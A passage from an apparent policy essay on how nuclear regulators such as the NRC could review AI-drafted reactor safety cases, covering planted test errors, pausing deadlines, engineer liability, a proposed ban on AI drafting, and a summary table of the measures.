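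Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags. But planted errors could lead to more false alarms, as in Wolfe's experiments. In a reactor review, false alarms would mean unnecessary questions to the applicant.

A planted error could survive into a real licence, but the NRC could avoid this by using old applications, or a separate copy with a sealed list of the changes. It would also have to keep the results out of staff appraisals, or reviewers would start flagging everything. The same test would show whether AI checkers find the errors that people miss. No nuclear regulator appears to have published such a trial, and this is probably the biggest gap a regulator could close by itself.

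### Deadlines, staff and signatures

Dave found that formal questions and audits dominate the NRC's exchanges with applicants. If an applicant takes 60 days to answer each question and needs three rounds to settle a point, about six months pass. If an 18-month deadline keeps running during that time, the applicant's poor answers use up a third of the review. AI will shorten the wait, but the reviewer must still read a weak answer that arrives in two days and write another question.

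A deadline could instead pause when staff judge an answer inadequate, and restart when an adequate one arrives. A quick reply that avoids the question would then give applicants no advantage over taking the time to do the work. Executive Order 14300 seems to allow this, because it lets deadlines stop when the applicant is at fault. The NRC could define an unsupported answer as such a fault when it writes its rule on binding deadlines. The FDA can similarly extend a drug's review deadline by three months when the company submits a major amendment.

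A regulator could abuse the pause to hide its own delays, for example by asking a trivial question whenever it is running late. It should publish how many days each review was paused and why, and let a manager outside the review team settle disputes.

Pauses, sampling and fees make better use of reviewers' hours, but only more staff can add hours. At six minutes each, checking all 2,000 significant statements in the example would take 200 hours, compared with the 50 that the reviewer spends on 500. The extra 150 hours are a tenth of a specialist's year, which even a shrinking agency could provide, and would cut the chance of finding none of the four significant errors to less than 1 per cent. Replacing someone who can see that a hazard is missing is much harder, and no agency can train such a person within the 18 months of one review.

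Regulators could have applicants do more of the checking by requiring a named engineer to sign each chapter and be personally liable for it. NRC rules already allow action against individuals who knowingly submit false information, but an engineer who trusts a wrong AI draft doesn't know it is false. A stricter rule would require her to certify that she had compared the chapter with its sources, and would punish her if she hadn't.

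Lawyers have worked under a similar rule for years, and many have still filed AI-fabricated material. Nobody knows how many more would have without the threat of sanctions. Liability can also fall on the wrong person. If managers give an engineer two days to check 200 pages, she may sign because she fears for her job, and then take the blame for their schedule. She would need the authority to refuse to sign, and protection if she does. She would also need to be competent. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest keeping minimum qualifications for jobs in which people work with AI.

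### Should governments ban AI drafting?

The AI Now Institute wants the US government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. It argues that language models are often inaccurate and tend to overgeneralise scientific findings, and that small errors in this field can be catastrophic. Overgeneralising is a particular danger in a safety case. For example, a test report might record that a valve closed in all ten trials at 20°C. If the AI then writes that the valve closes reliably, the claim has a real source but is still wrong for a valve that must work in hot steam.

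A ban on AI drafting has more in its favor than the AI Now Institute says. If people had to write every document, long documents would again take applicants effort to produce, and poor writing would more often be a sign of careless analysis. Engineers would also have to work through the material themselves. And a regulator that has never measured how many errors its reviewers miss has some reason to keep out a new source of errors until it has measured this.

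The main practical objection to a ban on AI drafting is that nobody could enforce it. An engineer can edit AI text until no one can tell where it came from, and the companies most likely to break the rule are those in the greatest hurry. They would then use AI without disclosing it or keeping provenance records. The AI Now Institute's wording also seems to cover the regulator's own tools, so NRC staff would lose software that helps them search old decisions and compare documents.

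Supporters of AI in safety documents add that people make mistakes too, as World Nuclear News puts it. That answer is incomplete until someone compares the errors that remain in AI and human drafts after review.

A narrower rule fits the evidence better. The NRC could refuse any AI-written statement about a plant that lacks a provenance record, and require engineers to identify the hazards themselves and certify which calculations they have done. Meanwhile, it could compare AI and human drafts using the approved safety analyses that the Department of Energy hopes to collect for its pilot. If the AI drafts were worse after checking, a temporary ban would be justified, even though it would be hard to enforce.

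### Which measure addresses which failure

Most of the measures address statements that are wrong or unsupported. To find a hazard that the safety case omits, a regulator has to rely mainly on experienced staff and on questioning the applicant's engineers.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter acceptance review | Drafts that nobody has checked | Misses isolated errors |
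| Disclosure of AI use | Reviewers don't know how the applicant produced the text | Vague or false disclosures |
| Page limits | Too much to read | Material moves into supporting files |
| Hourly fees | Padding costs the applicant nothing | Fee caps, and a shortage of people to hire |
| Provenance records | Invented facts and facts from other plants | The source itself may be wrong |
| Machine-checkable data | Numbers that differ between chapters | One wrong entry spreads everywhere |
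| Risk-targeted sampling | Too few checks on vital claims | The risk ranking may be wrong |
| Confirmatory analysis | Wrong results and calculations nobody did | Slow, and may reuse wrong inputs |
| Oral questioning | Engineers who don't understand their safety case, and some missing hazards | Rewards fluent or well-rehearsed speakers |
| Planted errors | Reviewers who miss errors without knowing it | Planted errors may be too easy |
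| Deadlines that pause | Poor answers that use up review time | The regulator can hide its own delays |
| More specialist staff | Too few hours, and missing hazards | Takes years |
| Personal liability | Signing without checking | May punish people who had no power to refuse |
| Ban on AI drafting | Errors and lost understanding that AI drafting causes | Hidden use, and the loss of helpful tools |
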